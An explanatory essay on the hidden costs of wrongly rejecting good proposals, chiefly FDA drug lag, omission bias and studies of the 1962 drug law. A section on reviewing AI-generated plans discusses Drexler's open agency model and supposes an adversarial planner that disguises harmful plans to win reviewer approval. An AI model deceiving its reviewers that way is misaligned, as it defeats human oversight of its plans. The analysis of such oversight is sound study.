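# The Hidden Costs of Wrongly Rejecting Good Proposals: Drug Approval, Other Licensing Regimes and the Review of AI-Generated Plans

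## What is a wrongful rejection, and why is it hard to see?

Under an approval regime, a proposal may not go ahead until a reviewer approves it. Medicines are the standard example. In the United States, a company must test a new drug on animals and then on people, send the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and not sell the drug until the agency finds it safe and effective. Regulators license nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops in much the same way, and ethics boards must approve medical research before it starts. A newer example is the review of AI-generated plans, in which people or other AI systems check a plan before anyone acts on it.

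Reviewers have to decide before they know how a proposal will turn out, so they can make two kinds of mistake. They make a wrongful approval when they let through a proposal that does harm or does not work, and a wrongful rejection when they refuse, delay or deter one that would have done good. Drug statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors. The names come from hypothesis testing, where the tester starts by assuming that a drug does nothing and gives up that assumption only on strong evidence.

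| | The proposal is good | The proposal is bad |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approves it | Correct approval | Wrongful approval |
| The reviewer refuses it | Wrongful rejection | Correct refusal |

With a fixed body of evidence, a reviewer can reduce wrongful approvals only by increasing wrongful rejections, and vice versa. Raising the approval threshold, meaning the strength of evidence required for approval, stops more bad proposals but also more good ones. Gathering more evidence can reduce both errors, but it takes time and money. In *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, the economists Daniel Klein and Alex Tabarrok, who run a website critical of the FDA, argue that an agency can make too few wrongful approvals, if the caution that prevents hundreds of deaths from bad drugs also leads to thousands of deaths from the lack of good ones.

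### Refused, delayed or never proposed

Refusal is the plainest form of wrongful rejection. The FDA now refuses applications by sending companies "complete response letters", which state that it cannot approve the application in its present form. Sam Kazman, a lawyer at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives an older example in his article *Deadly Overcaution* (about 1990). In the early 1970s a company applied to sell levamisole as a treatment for worms. The FDA never approved the application, officially because adequate worm medicines already existed. Years later the drug showed enough promise against colon cancer that the agency allowed its distribution while trials were still running. Kazman suspects that the agency had feared unauthorised use against cancer all along.

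Many refusals turn into delays. In May 1987 an FDA advisory committee voted against TPA, a genetically engineered drug that dissolves the clots behind heart attacks, because it wanted proof that treated patients lived longer. The agency approved TPA later that year, when it was already available in eight other countries. The gap between a medicine's availability in one country and its approval in another is called drug lag, a term that also covers the extra time a rule adds. A delay harms anyone who dies or deteriorates while waiting. Even a good proposal takes time to check, so whether waiting harmed people is a separate question from whether the reviewer was at fault.

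Some proposals are never made. Trials and applications cost so much that companies drop some drug candidates before any regulator hears of them, which is called drug loss. According to Madden's *A Clinical Trial for the FDA's Clinical Trial Process*, companies also submit fewer drugs for testing, neglect rare illnesses, and prefer small improvements for large markets to riskier attempts at large improvements. A critic quoted in the Goldwater Institute's *Studied to Death* (2018) expects small companies in particular to avoid products that need long-term studies. Tabarrok adds in *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article for the Foundation for Economic Education, that studies of the best trial design often take the supply of drugs as fixed. If more expensive trials shrink that supply, such studies understate the harm caused by caution.

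### The seen and the unseen

Economists have long had terms for losses of this kind. The French writer Frédéric Bastiat opened *What is Seen and What is Not Seen*, published in July 1850, with the example of a boy who carelessly breaks a window. His father pays a glazier six francs to replace the pane, and onlookers console themselves that accidents keep glaziers in work. They see the glazier's gain but not the loss to the shoemaker, from whom the father would otherwise have bought a pair of shoes. Econlib's translation describes the shoemaker as "always in the shadow". Bastiat thought that a good economist differs from a bad one only in taking such unseen effects into account.

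A patient who never gets a useful drug is in a similar position to Bastiat's shoemaker, but is even harder to find. Bastiat could deduce the shoemaker's loss because the father could spend his six francs only once. The patient's loss depends on whether the drug would have worked, and a refusal often stops the testing that would have shown whether it did.

A wrongful rejection leaves less evidence of harm than a wrongful approval. When a harmful drug goes on sale, some of the people who take it fall ill, and doctors, relatives and reporters can connect the illness to the drug. The company recalls it, and injured patients sue the company, though not the FDA's reviewers, who are immune from liability. After a wrongful rejection, there is no product to recall and no seller to sue. A doctor tells a patient whom the drug could have helped that nothing more can be done, and when the patient dies,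 the death certificate lists the disease as the cause.

Even a patient who knows about the missing drug can rarely claim to have been harmed by its absence. In *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* (Competitive Enterprise Institute, around 2010), Kazman gives the example of interleukin-2, a treatment for advanced kidney cancer that the FDA took more than three years to approve. In trials it brought remissions of six months or longer to 15 to 20% of patients and killed about 5%. Doctors could identify many of the patients who died from the treatment, but nobody could have known which of the people who died of kidney cancer during the review would have been helped by the drug.

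A bad approval also tends to come to light, because doctors go on learning about the drug from the patients who take it. Tabarrok holds that wrongful rejections, by contrast, are almost never corrected, because nothing more is learned about a refused drug. Madden similarly complains that the FDA has to trade safety against speed but gets no feedback on how well it has done so. In 1989, Kazman asked the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, whether anyone could audit the cost of review times. Young thought that it could be done and that others should do it.

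Critics sometimes draw this contrast too sharply. Wrongful approvals include drugs that merely fail to work, and a patient's death after taking a useless drug looks much like a death that occurred because an effective one was unavailable. Some harmful drugs are nearly as hard to detect. The painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks, but a doctor looking at one patient's heart attack could not tell whether Vioxx had caused it. The contrast is strongest for a drug like thalidomide, the sedative that caused thousands of unmistakable birth defects outside the United States around 1960.

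The victims of delay are sometimes visible. People with AIDS in the 1980s knew which drugs were in testing and organised to get them, and in October 1988 they demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters. Kazman treats AIDS as the major exception, and the case suggests that visibility depends on whether victims know that a treatment exists and whether they can find one another.

### How many people died yesterday?

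Kazman is best known for a question to ask whenever the FDA announces an important approval: if the drug will start saving lives tomorrow, how many people died yesterday waiting for the agency to act? By "yesterday" he means the whole review period, which at the time usually lasted two to three years.

Kazman estimates how many deaths misoprostol, a drug that prevents the stomach ulcers caused by aspirin and similar painkillers, could have prevented during its FDA review. The FDA estimated that these ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year. The drug reportedly prevented 94% of the ulcers, and the review took nine and a half months. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 7,400 to 14,900 deaths, which Kazman rounds to between 8,000 and 15,000.

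The estimate assumes that everyone at risk would have taken the drug, and that fatal ulcers would have fallen by the same proportion as ulcers in general. Kazman concedes that uptake is never immediate or complete, but replies that the review delayed every stage of adoption by nine and a half months. His reply addresses slow uptake but not incomplete uptake. His estimate for streptokinase, another clot-dissolving drug, is better supported because trials had measured deaths directly. About 700,000 heart attack patients entered US hospitals each year, 9% of them died there, and the drug cut those deaths by 18%. That works out to about 11,000 lives a year, or 22,000 over a two-year review.

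Both figures include only what patients lost while the agency examined good drugs. They leave out whatever patients gained when the same process stopped bad ones. Kazman's question draws attention to the losses, but judging the FDA also requires counting the gains.

### The "invisible graveyard"

Critics say the people in Kazman's answer lie in an "invisible graveyard", their term for everyone who died because a regulator refused or delayed a treatment that would have saved them. Writers have credited the phrase both to Tabarrok and to Bartley Madden, an independent researcher who campaigned to let patients buy drugs that had passed only the first round of safety tests.

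The written evidence favours Madden as the source of "invisible graveyard", though it does not prove that he coined the phrase. Madden (2004), in *Breaking the FDA Monopoly*, wrote of the "currently unknowable cost" of delayed medicines and abandoned innovations, but did not yet use the phrase. In May 2009, a column by Deroy Murdock in The Washington Times (2009) quoted him on "an invisible graveyard of enormous size". The page for Milt Rosenberg's *The Invisible Graveyard* (2018) records that the Chicago radio host interviewed Madden about it in 2010. Bate (2023), in *Making Sure New Medicines Are Safe, Effective, and Approved Quickly*, also credits Madden. Tabarrok's 2015 article says that the bodies "are buried in an invisible graveyard" without claiming the image as his own. Tabarrok holds a professorship named after Madden, which may have helped to blur the attribution.

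The metaphor can mislead readers about the size of the loss. Murdock's column says that almost 28,000 women died waiting for the breast cancer drug Tykerb between June 2004 and March 2007, and that the drug could have added eight months to their lives. On those figures, the delay shortened each woman's life by months at most. That is a serious loss, but a much smaller one than 28,000 deaths that a drug would have prevented. Measuring the loss in life-years, where one life-year is a year of life gained or lost by one person, captures this difference.

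The same column opens with a highly visible victim. Abigail Burroughs, a student with head and neck cancer, died at 21 after trying for seven months to obtain an experimental drug. A patients' group named after her sued the FDA for access to such drugs. In August 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that patients have no right to them, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case.

### The precautionary principle

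Tabarrok blames the deaths on the "precautionary principle", a family of rules that put the burden of proof on whoever proposes something that might do harm. These rules vary considerably in strength.

Governments adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle in the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development. Under its Principle 15, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. This shifts the burden of proof only partly. Proponents can no longer object to such measures just because the danger is unproven, but the measures must still be worth their cost, and a reviewer can count forgone benefits as part of that cost.

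In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin stated a strong form of the precautionary principle. Their statement calls for precautionary measures when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It adds that the proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". It sets no threshold for how serious the harm must be and does not mention cost. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that strong versions of the principle, taken literally, also forbid refusals, since withholding a heart drug threatens health too.

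US drug law moved towards the strong form in 1962. Before then, an application took effect unless the FDA denied it. Afterwards, a drug stayed off the market unless the agency found it safe and effective.

### When an AI system makes the proposal

People who design safeguards for advanced AI have also proposed approval regimes. In the "open agency" model of Eric Drexler, a researcher then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, no single system both decides what to do and does it. Generative models, such as the language models behind chatbots, write a variety of plans on request. Other systems criticise and compare the plans and help people choose among them. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while independent monitors watch for reasons to revise it. Drexler thinks the arrangement suits large tasks such as building a factory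 or developing a drug. The researcher known as davidad built on the idea in a draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. In March 2024 he marked the draft as largely outdated by a later programme, Safeguarded AI, which he still counts as an open agency architecture.

Drexler notes that even when the work is divided, arbitrarily capable models could fill any of the roles, so people may end up judging plans from a planner (an AI system that writes plans for others to review and carry out) that understands the subject better than they do. He also remarks that poorly explained plans are "good candidates for rejection". This is a sensible working rule that places the burden of proof on the planner, but reviewers who follow it will also discard some good plans that are hard to explain. In Drexler's scheme most plans are discarded anyway, so the loss from rejecting any one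 of them depends on whether an equally good plan remains.

How many good plans a reviewer refuses depends heavily on what the reviewer believes about the planner. The reviewer may think it is fallible, meaning that it makes mistakes but does not try to mislead, or adversarial, meaning that it shapes its plans so that harmful ones win approval. Drexler mostly has fallible planners in mind, systems that "usually do approximately what humans intend". He contrasts his model with an older picture in which people face a single, powerful and possibly deceptive agent, though he still wants safeguards against dangerous agents.

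Suppose a reviewer receives 100 plans, ten of them harmful. If the planner is fallible, its bad plans will tend to show ordinary signs of error, such as a forgotten cost or a step that contradicts another. Rejecting the 15 plans with visible flaws might stop eight of the ten harmful ones and lose seven good ones. An adversarial planner will have removed those signs from its harmful plans, so to stop them the reviewer has to reject plans for features that good plans share, such as being too complicated to check in full. If 60 of the 100 plans are that complicated, including all ten harmful ones, rejecting all 60 stops every harmful plan but loses 50 good ones. These numbers are invented, but in general a reviewer who suspects deception can trust less of what a plan appears to show, and so must reject more good plans.

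## Do reviewers fear wrongful approvals more than wrongful rejections?

Critics of the FDA argue that even a conscientious reviewer will reject too many good drugs, because people blame officials for visible harm. After a wrongful approval, reporters and politicians ask who let the drug through, and the reviewer's career and the agency's standing suffer. A wrongful rejection usually has no such consequences, so a reviewer who wants to avoid blame will demand stronger evidence than the public interest requires.

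Suppose that approving a bad drug and refusing a good one would harm the public equally. A reviewer who cared only about the public would approve any drug that was more likely good than bad. A reviewer who expected nine times as much blame for a wrongful approval as for a wrongful rejection would approve only drugs with a better than 90% chance of being good. The second reviewer would refuse every drug with a 50% to 90% chance of being good, although approving them would help the public on balance.

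Klein and Tabarrok quote an example from Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994. In the early 1980s his team was ready to recommend approval of genetically engineered human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". The FDA nevertheless approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after the company applied. The story is good evidence that officials feared wrongful approvals, although in this case the fear delayed patients' access only a little.

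### Congress and the FDA

Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner from 1973 to 1976, made the best-known statement of the problem. He said he could not find any case in which a congressional committee had investigated the FDA's failure to approve a new drug, while hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count. Staff could see that approving a controversial drug would probably bring an investigation, but "whenever such a drug is disapproved, no inquiry will be made". Kazman repeats the remark in his article for the Competitive Enterprise Institute and took it from page 5 of *The Regulation of Pharmaceuticals* (1983), by the economists Henry Grabowski and John Vernon.

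Schmidt described one such hearing in an oral history that the FDA recorded in 1985. He recalled going to a Senate hearing chaired by Edward Kennedy prepared to discuss the drug approval process, and being "ambushed" by accusations from his own staff. He and his senior colleagues spent weeks answering the accusations, and he thought they could have spent that time approving drugs.

Those accusations complicate the argument from blame. According to another FDA oral history, John Nestor and several other reviewers told the August 1974 hearing that they had been pressured to approve drugs they considered unproven or even unsafe. As Schmidt said, the senators were attacking the agency for approving too much, but the reviewers were describing managers who leaned towards approval. Schmidt did not know at first whether the charges were true. After investigating, he came to think that many were baseless,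 and he said that an outside panel had essentially confirmed his findings. Either way, people at different levels of one agency can feel pressure in opposite directions.

Schmidt's description of Congress was also out of date within a few years. In May 1977 a House subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, to find out whether FDA delays were keeping important drugs from Americans. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1980) reports that FDA officials said hearings in the late 1960s and early 1970s had made the agency very cautious, but that the current Congress seemed to favour approving more drugs. They added that scrutiny from either side slows reviews, because staff write more documentation to defend themselves.

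GAO's auditors also visited eight European countries, where parliaments rarely questioned drug regulators directly and committees of outside experts shared or made the decisions. All of these countries except Sweden approved drugs considerably faster than the United States did. This fits the argument from blame, since a regulator who can point to an expert committee has less to fear. Yet Sweden was slow even though its expert committee had full power to decide. The countries also differed in other ways, such as how readily they accepted foreign trials.

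Reviews can also be slow for reasons other than fear. GAO traced much of the delay to vague guidelines, late feedback and incomplete applications from companies. Understaffing also slows reviews. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) found that, across 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 extra staff.

### Omission bias

The argument from blame assumes that people condemn harm caused by an approval more than equal harm caused by a refusal. Psychologists have studied a general tendency like this, called omission bias, to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or even greater harm allowed by doing nothing.

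The experiments closest to drug approval are in *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990). In one of them, 20 people imagined a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu completely but might kill some children. Participants gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival should have accepted 9 in 10,000, but the average answer was about 5.5. When Ritov and Baron asked about supporting a law to vaccinate all children, which is closer to a regulator's decision, the average was almost the same, about 5.8.

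Participants became even more cautious when told that some children were especially susceptible to the vaccine's side effects and that no available test could identify them. The overall risk had not changed, yet the average for their own child fell to about 4.4. Ritov and Baron's explanation is that people who notice a gap in their information want to fill it before they act, even when they cannot. Drug reviewers notice such gaps all the time and can ask for another study.

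It remains unclear how common the bias is. Ritov and Baron wrote in 1990 that most participants in their studies showed no bias. But in *Reference points and omission bias* (1994), Baron and Ritov reported that most people in the earlier flu experiment had answered well below 9. They also cited a survey of real decisions about whooping cough vaccine, in which mothers who showed the bias were more likely to resist vaccination. That survey, reported by Asch, Baron and colleagues in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, went to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the vaccine, so the sample was not typical.

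Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, doubted that the bias affected vaccination. They surveyed 103 students and 192 other adults, and a clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate when the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced. After further experiments, they concluded that earlier measures of the bias had overstated people's reluctance to vaccinate. Participants chose whichever option they expected to regret least, which led some to vaccinate and others not to.

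The evidence is firmer on how people judge others. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated a classic experiment with 313 Americans. In one story, a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. In some versions he recommends a salad dressing that he knows the opponent is allergic to, and in another he says nothing while the opponent orders it. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could compare them. Those who read about the recommendation still judged the player's conduct more immoral than those who read about the silence, by a little under half a standard deviation, and held him more responsible.

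A meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combines 21 samples from 13 articles and finds an average effect of similar size, 0.45 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.14 to 0.77, and there are some signs that journals published positive results more readily. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for people's own decisions. This pattern supports the claim that the public will blame a reviewer more for approving a harmful drug than for withholding a good one. It gives less support to the idea that reviewers themselves instinctively prefer to refuse.

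Professional responsibility may weaken or even reverse the bias. Ritov and Baron mention earlier work in which people in positions of responsibility preferred harmful action to harmful inaction. *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, a poster by Yeung, Yay and Feldman on an early version of the meta-analysis, suggests that the bias may weaken when the decision-maker has a lot of responsibility for the person at risk. Regulators are paid to take responsibility, so results from students and online volunteers may not apply to them.

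The bias also depends on what happens if nobody acts. In experiments that Baron and Ritov describe, participants who had to act to keep things as they were preferred to let them change. A preference for inaction would therefore have favoured approval under US drug law before 1962 and refusal since.

### Reputation with several audiences

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, gives a fuller account of the FDA's motives in *Reputation and Power* (2010). In his view, the agency protects its reputation with several audiences, including Congress, doctors, scientists, drug companies, patients and the press. These audiences want different things, so scientists may admire the agency for rejecting a weak trial that patients wanted it to accept. Carpenter also warns against treating the FDA as a single decision-maker. He told Pharmaceutical Executive, in *Science and Politics at the FDA*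 (2010), that its officials have "sharp internal disagreements about process and outcomes".

In Carpenter's theory, approval is a decision about when to stop waiting. The agency learns more about a drug the longer it waits, and it cannot easily reverse an approval without admitting a mistake. Waiting therefore protects its reputation, but it also has a downside, which grows when the people who want the drug can complain publicly.

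Carpenter's account predicts that the FDA's caution will vary with the disease, and that the agency will move faster where patients are organised and visible. Simple blame avoidance would instead make it cautious about every risky drug. In a 2002 statistical study, Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs sooner for diseases with wealthier patient organisations and more press coverage. Sicker patients may also attract more money and coverage, so part of the difference may reflect medical need.

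The epilepsy drug sodium valproate is an early example of patients' representatives helping a drug that its maker had not put forward. The FDA approved it in 1978, about six years after it went on sale in Switzerland. FDA officials told GAO that the Epilepsy Foundation of America had influenced the agency to make the manufacturer apply, and had raised the drug's priority.

### Pressure to approve

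AIDS activists applied this kind of pressure on a much larger scale. In the 1970s, patients played almost no part in FDA decisions. By the end of the 1980s, the agency let some patients take promising drugs before final approval, allowed individuals to import limited amounts of unapproved medicines, and accepted data from community-based trials. An interviewee quoted in *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* says that FDA officials "didn't realize they were protecting people to death" until people with HIV made them see it.

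Activism was probably not the only reason AIDS drugs arrived quickly. The FDA reviewed AZT, the first AIDS drug, in a record 107 days and approved it in March 1987, well over a year before the demonstration at its headquarters. AZT was the only treatment for a disease that killed nearly everyone who had it, and the agency had been giving priority to some important drugs since 1975. Kazman still thinks AIDS drugs would have arrived far more slowly if the patients had been no better organised than people with most other fatal diseases.

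Some of the pressure from patients' groups comes partly from industry. *Drug Money*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes how the FDA invited patient advocates, some from groups with ties to industry, to speak at a public event about its five-year agreement with drug companies. The advocates praised the agreement. Companies can gain support for faster approval in this way, and since 1992 they have also paid fees that fund the reviews.

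In the late 1990s, Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for stricter regulation, surveyed FDA medical officers, and 34 said that they were under more pressure to approve new drugs than before 1995. Twelve officers named a total of 25 drugs they had reviewed in the previous three years that they thought the agency had approved too fast. Officers with complaints may have been more likely to reply, and their opinions do not prove that the drugs were bad. Still, reviewers would not have described their work this way if they had simply been free to protect themselves by refusing approval.

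The evidence that the FDA was biased towards refusal is therefore strongest for the late 1960s and early 1970s, when Congress mostly punished approvals and few patients knew about the drugs they were missing. It is weaker for later decades, and weakest for drugs with organised patients, a determined sponsor or managers committed to speed. None of it shows how many good drugs the FDA refused or delayed out of fear, since officials can feel strong pressure and still decide correctly.

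### Reviewers inside an AI company

An employee who reviews AI-generated plans for a company that profits from carrying them out would face a different mix of pressures. The colleagues waiting for a plan, who may include the reviewer's own manager, know that it exists and what they would lose if it were refused. They are more like AIDS activists than like Kazman's unknowing patients. If the plan's harm would fall on outsiders or appear years later, the reviewer may hear few complaints about approving it.

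Blame would still encourage caution when a bad plan could cause a sudden, obvious disaster, because injured people can sue the company and the company can dismiss the reviewer. But responsibility may be hard to assign. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that FDA-style licensing would fit advanced AI models poorly, partly because AI work is spread among many actors. That spread could also let each person who checked a plan blame someone else.

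These incentives suggest that an in-house reviewer would be too lenient with profitable plans whose harms are slow or scattered, and too strict with plans whose failures would make headlines. The reviewer might also reject useful plans that mainly benefit people outside the company, because nobody inside would press for them. If the company's default is to let plans go ahead unless someone objects, the reviewer has to act to refuse one, so any preference for inaction will favour approval.

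## What did the US drug law of 1962 cost in medicines lost or delayed?

Most attempts to measure wrongful rejections in medicine start with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, which made companies prove that a new drug works before they could sell it. The law changed the rules in one country on a known date, so researchers can compare the United States before and after the law, or compare it with countries that kept looser rules. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a statement of the critics' case, adds a comparison with "off-label" prescribing, in which doctors use an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved.

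### Thalidomide and the new law

The FDA judged thalidomide under a 1938 law, which required evidence of safety and gave the agency 60 days to object, extendable to 180. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, blocked the application because she thought the company had not tested the drug enough. In 1961 news arrived from West Germany of severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken the drug during pregnancy. President Kennedy later gave Kelsey a medal.

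Her decision is the standard example of a correct refusal. Dale Gieringer estimates in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985) that approving thalidomide could have harmed 10,000 to 19,000 Americans. By refusing it, the country gave up only a sedative. A greater benefit might have justified the risk. The political scientist David Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that an FDA lawyer told him thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia.

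Gieringer thinks the FDA was also lucky. In 13 of 22 later animal experiments, thalidomide showed no effect on the fetus, so more laboratory tests might have led the agency to approve it. Doctors discovered the danger only because people in other countries were taking the drug.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute calls it ironic that Congress responded to an unsafe drug by demanding proof of effectiveness. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, in an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, say the law would have done "little or nothing" to prevent the tragedy. This is fair criticism of the effectiveness rule, but the law also regulated drug testing. While Kelsey was keeping thalidomide out of pharmacies, American doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets for "experimental" use. About 20,000 patients took the drug, and doctors had no duty to tell them it was experimental.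 According to Seidman, ten women who obtained it in the United States had babies with deformities. The new law required companies to get the FDA's permission and patients' consent before testing a drug on people.

The law also removed the deadline for the FDA's decisions and required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" as proof that a drug worked. Applications became much longer. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for one product in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958 and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968.

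### Peltzman's estimate

The economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious cost-benefit study of the law, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, in 1973. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before. Companies introduced about 41 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate how much of this fall the law had caused, Peltzman predicted how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. He assumed that companies develop more drugs when they expect the market to grow. His model predicted the number of new drugs each year from recent prescription sales, recent spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. Fitted to the years 1948 to 1962, it explained 80% of the variation. When he entered the sales and spending figures for later years, the model predicted 41 new drugs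 a year. Companies introduced about 25 fewer than that, and he attributed the whole gap to the law.

The missing drugs might have been useless, so Peltzman next estimated what they were worth. He used consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. A patient who would pay up to $10 for a prescription that costs $6 gains a surplus of $4. He inferred willingness to pay from the prices of new drugs and the share of prescriptions they took from older drugs of the same type. On this measure, the new drugs introduced in a single year gave patients an annual surplus of about $52 million before the law and $10 million after it.

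Patients would keep using those drugs, so he treated the $42 million difference as a loss that recurs every year. At a 10% discount rate, those recurring losses have a present value of $420 million, ten times the annual figure. Each further year under the law added another loss of that size.

This calculation assumes that doctors judged new drugs correctly. Supporters of the law believed that advertising had misled doctors. If so, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned the truth, but drugs introduced in 1960–62 had 8.3% of the prescriptions in their categories both one year and four years after launch. Their prices fell slightly, and from this Peltzman estimated that patients had wasted only $0.4 million on ineffective drugs in the first year.

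He then tried a test less favourable to his conclusion, using ratings by the American Medical Association (AMA). The ratings suggested that 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 might not work or were no better than something cheaper, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. By this test, the law saved patients up to $139 million on each year's new drugs, or $56 million after allowing for the falling sales of the poorly rated ones.

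Peltzman added about $50 million a year for weaker price competition. He concluded that the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10% tax on the $5 billion they spent on drugs each year, or $250 million to $500 million. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* says he found that the cost exceeded the benefits "by orders of magnitude". That is true only if waste is estimated from sales. Using the AMA's ratings instead, the cost was about two to seven times the benefit.

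Peltzman warned readers not to take the figures too literally. He had two estimates of how strongly sales responded to price, one ten times the other, and he used the midpoint. He also argued that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same results, because the law had not selectively screened out bad drugs. The AMA's ratings support this claim only weakly. The proportion of poorly rated drugs halved after the law, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

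### Did the law cause the fall, and were the missing drugs any good?

The number of new drugs was already falling before the law passed, from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before passage, as the FDA's defenders pointed out. Gieringer, who agrees with Peltzman about the FDA, concedes that a similar decline occurred abroad and that companies may have become more cautious of their own accord after thalidomide. Peltzman's model does reproduce the early fall. But it uses only 15 years of data, and its estimate of the law's effect would include anything else that reduced the supply of new drugs after 1962.

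The law probably caused much of the fall in new drugs, though not necessarily all of it, because the American flow also fell relative to Britain's. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. For the same later period, Peltzman found that the actual American flow was 66% below his model's prediction. A worldwide shortage of new drugs or a general fear of another thalidomide can't easily explain the relative fall, since either should have affected Britain too. Peltzman thought that even this comparison understated the law's effect, because British companies also dropped drugs that were too expensive to get approved in America. The economist Steven Wiggins, using only data from the 1970s, attributed a 60% reduction in new drugs to regulation.

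The value of the missing drugs is harder to establish. In 1973 the FDA told a Senate subcommittee that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, which would mean the law had mostly removed drugs of little value. Peltzman replied that the agency's criteria were subjective and that an unpublished version of its list showed a statistically significant change.

His own evidence depends on doctors noticing within four years that a drug does not work. Seidman gives reasons to doubt that they can, since doctors learn little from experience without controlled trials, rely heavily on drug companies for information and do not pay for the drugs. A useless treatment for an illness that usually clears up by itself could keep its market share for a long time. Even so, the 16 early drugs that the AMA rated poorly lost about 13% of their market share each year, so doctors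 seem to have learned something.

Peltzman did not count every missing product as a loss. New combinations and duplicates of existing drugs fell from about 298 a year to 94, but he assumed that these were worth no more to patients than their price.

The political scientists Daniel Carpenter, Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff argue that approval creates the confidence the drug market depends on. If people buy new drugs partly because a regulator has checked them, sales under one set of rules are a poor guide to what the same drugs would be worth under looser rules. Ramachandran (2025) made a related point in written testimony to a Senate committee, crediting the FDA with helping to advance the biotechnology industry.

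Peltzman's data do not fit the simplest version of this argument. If stricter approval had made doctors more confident, new drugs should have sold better after 1962. Instead, their average share of the categories they entered fell from 10.7% to 6.4%, while their prices relative to older drugs changed little. But these figures do not rule out the possibility that doctors' and patients' confidence would have fallen further after thalidomide if Congress had done nothing.

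### Britain and the drug lag

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, studied drugs that British doctors could prescribe and American doctors could not, so he did not have to value drugs that never existed. As Seidman describes, Wardell listed the drugs introduced in each country from 1962 to 1971, reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and surveyed doctors in both countries. British doctors considered the drugs important. Most American doctors had not heard of them, but those who had generally wanted them. Wardell concluded that Britain had gained more from earlier access than it had lost through side effects.

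The FDA at first denied that there was a lag. In 1973 Henry Simmons, the head of its Bureau of Drugs, told senators that he knew of no important foreign drug "known to be safe and effective" that was unavailable in the United States and had no good alternative there. Seidman calls this close to a tautology, since the FDA considered a drug "known to be safe and effective" only if the evidence was good enough for approval. In 1974 Richard Crout, by then the bureau's director, accepted that some foreign drugs offered potential gains, but said that any lag was an inevitable result of the legal standards.

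One FDA official may have caused part of the lag. FDA staff told Seidman that this official, who distrusted drug companies, had been able to block heart drugs, and that the agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972.

Americans were sometimes better off without a drug that was sold abroad. At the 1973 hearings Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Britain had and the United States did not. Peltzman mentioned two, including practolol, a heart drug that suited some asthma patients who could not tolerate the American alternative. According to Gieringer, doctors discovered practolol's side effects only after 250,000 patient-years of use in Britain, and about 1,000 people made claims for injuries. Its maker had never applied to the FDA. A list of missing drugs drawn up in 1973 would have counted practolol as a loss to Americans.

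### Gieringer's count of lives

Gieringer, a policy consultant at Stanford, tried to measure regulation's effects in lives instead of money. He estimated that new drugs had reduced the American death rate by 50 to 102 deaths per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977, mainly by preventing strokes and other effects of high blood pressure. He based these "best guess" figures on mortality statistics and discussions with medical experts.

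Spread over 27 years, this means each year's progress lowered the death rate by a further two to four per 100,000. A country that is always one year behind misses that reduction every year, which in a population of about 200 million comes to 37,000 to 76,000 deaths a decade. Reported approval times for important drugs averaged 8 to 19 months. Gieringer used delays of that length and left tuberculosis out of the lower estimates because its main drugs arrived before 1950. The resulting range was 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade.

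He compared this with the drug disasters that the United States had avoided. If it had suffered them at the same rate as other developed countries, it would have had another 1,000 deaths and 8,000 injuries over 30 years. His generous estimate was that American strictness prevented 5,000 casualties a decade, or 10,000 in the worst case.

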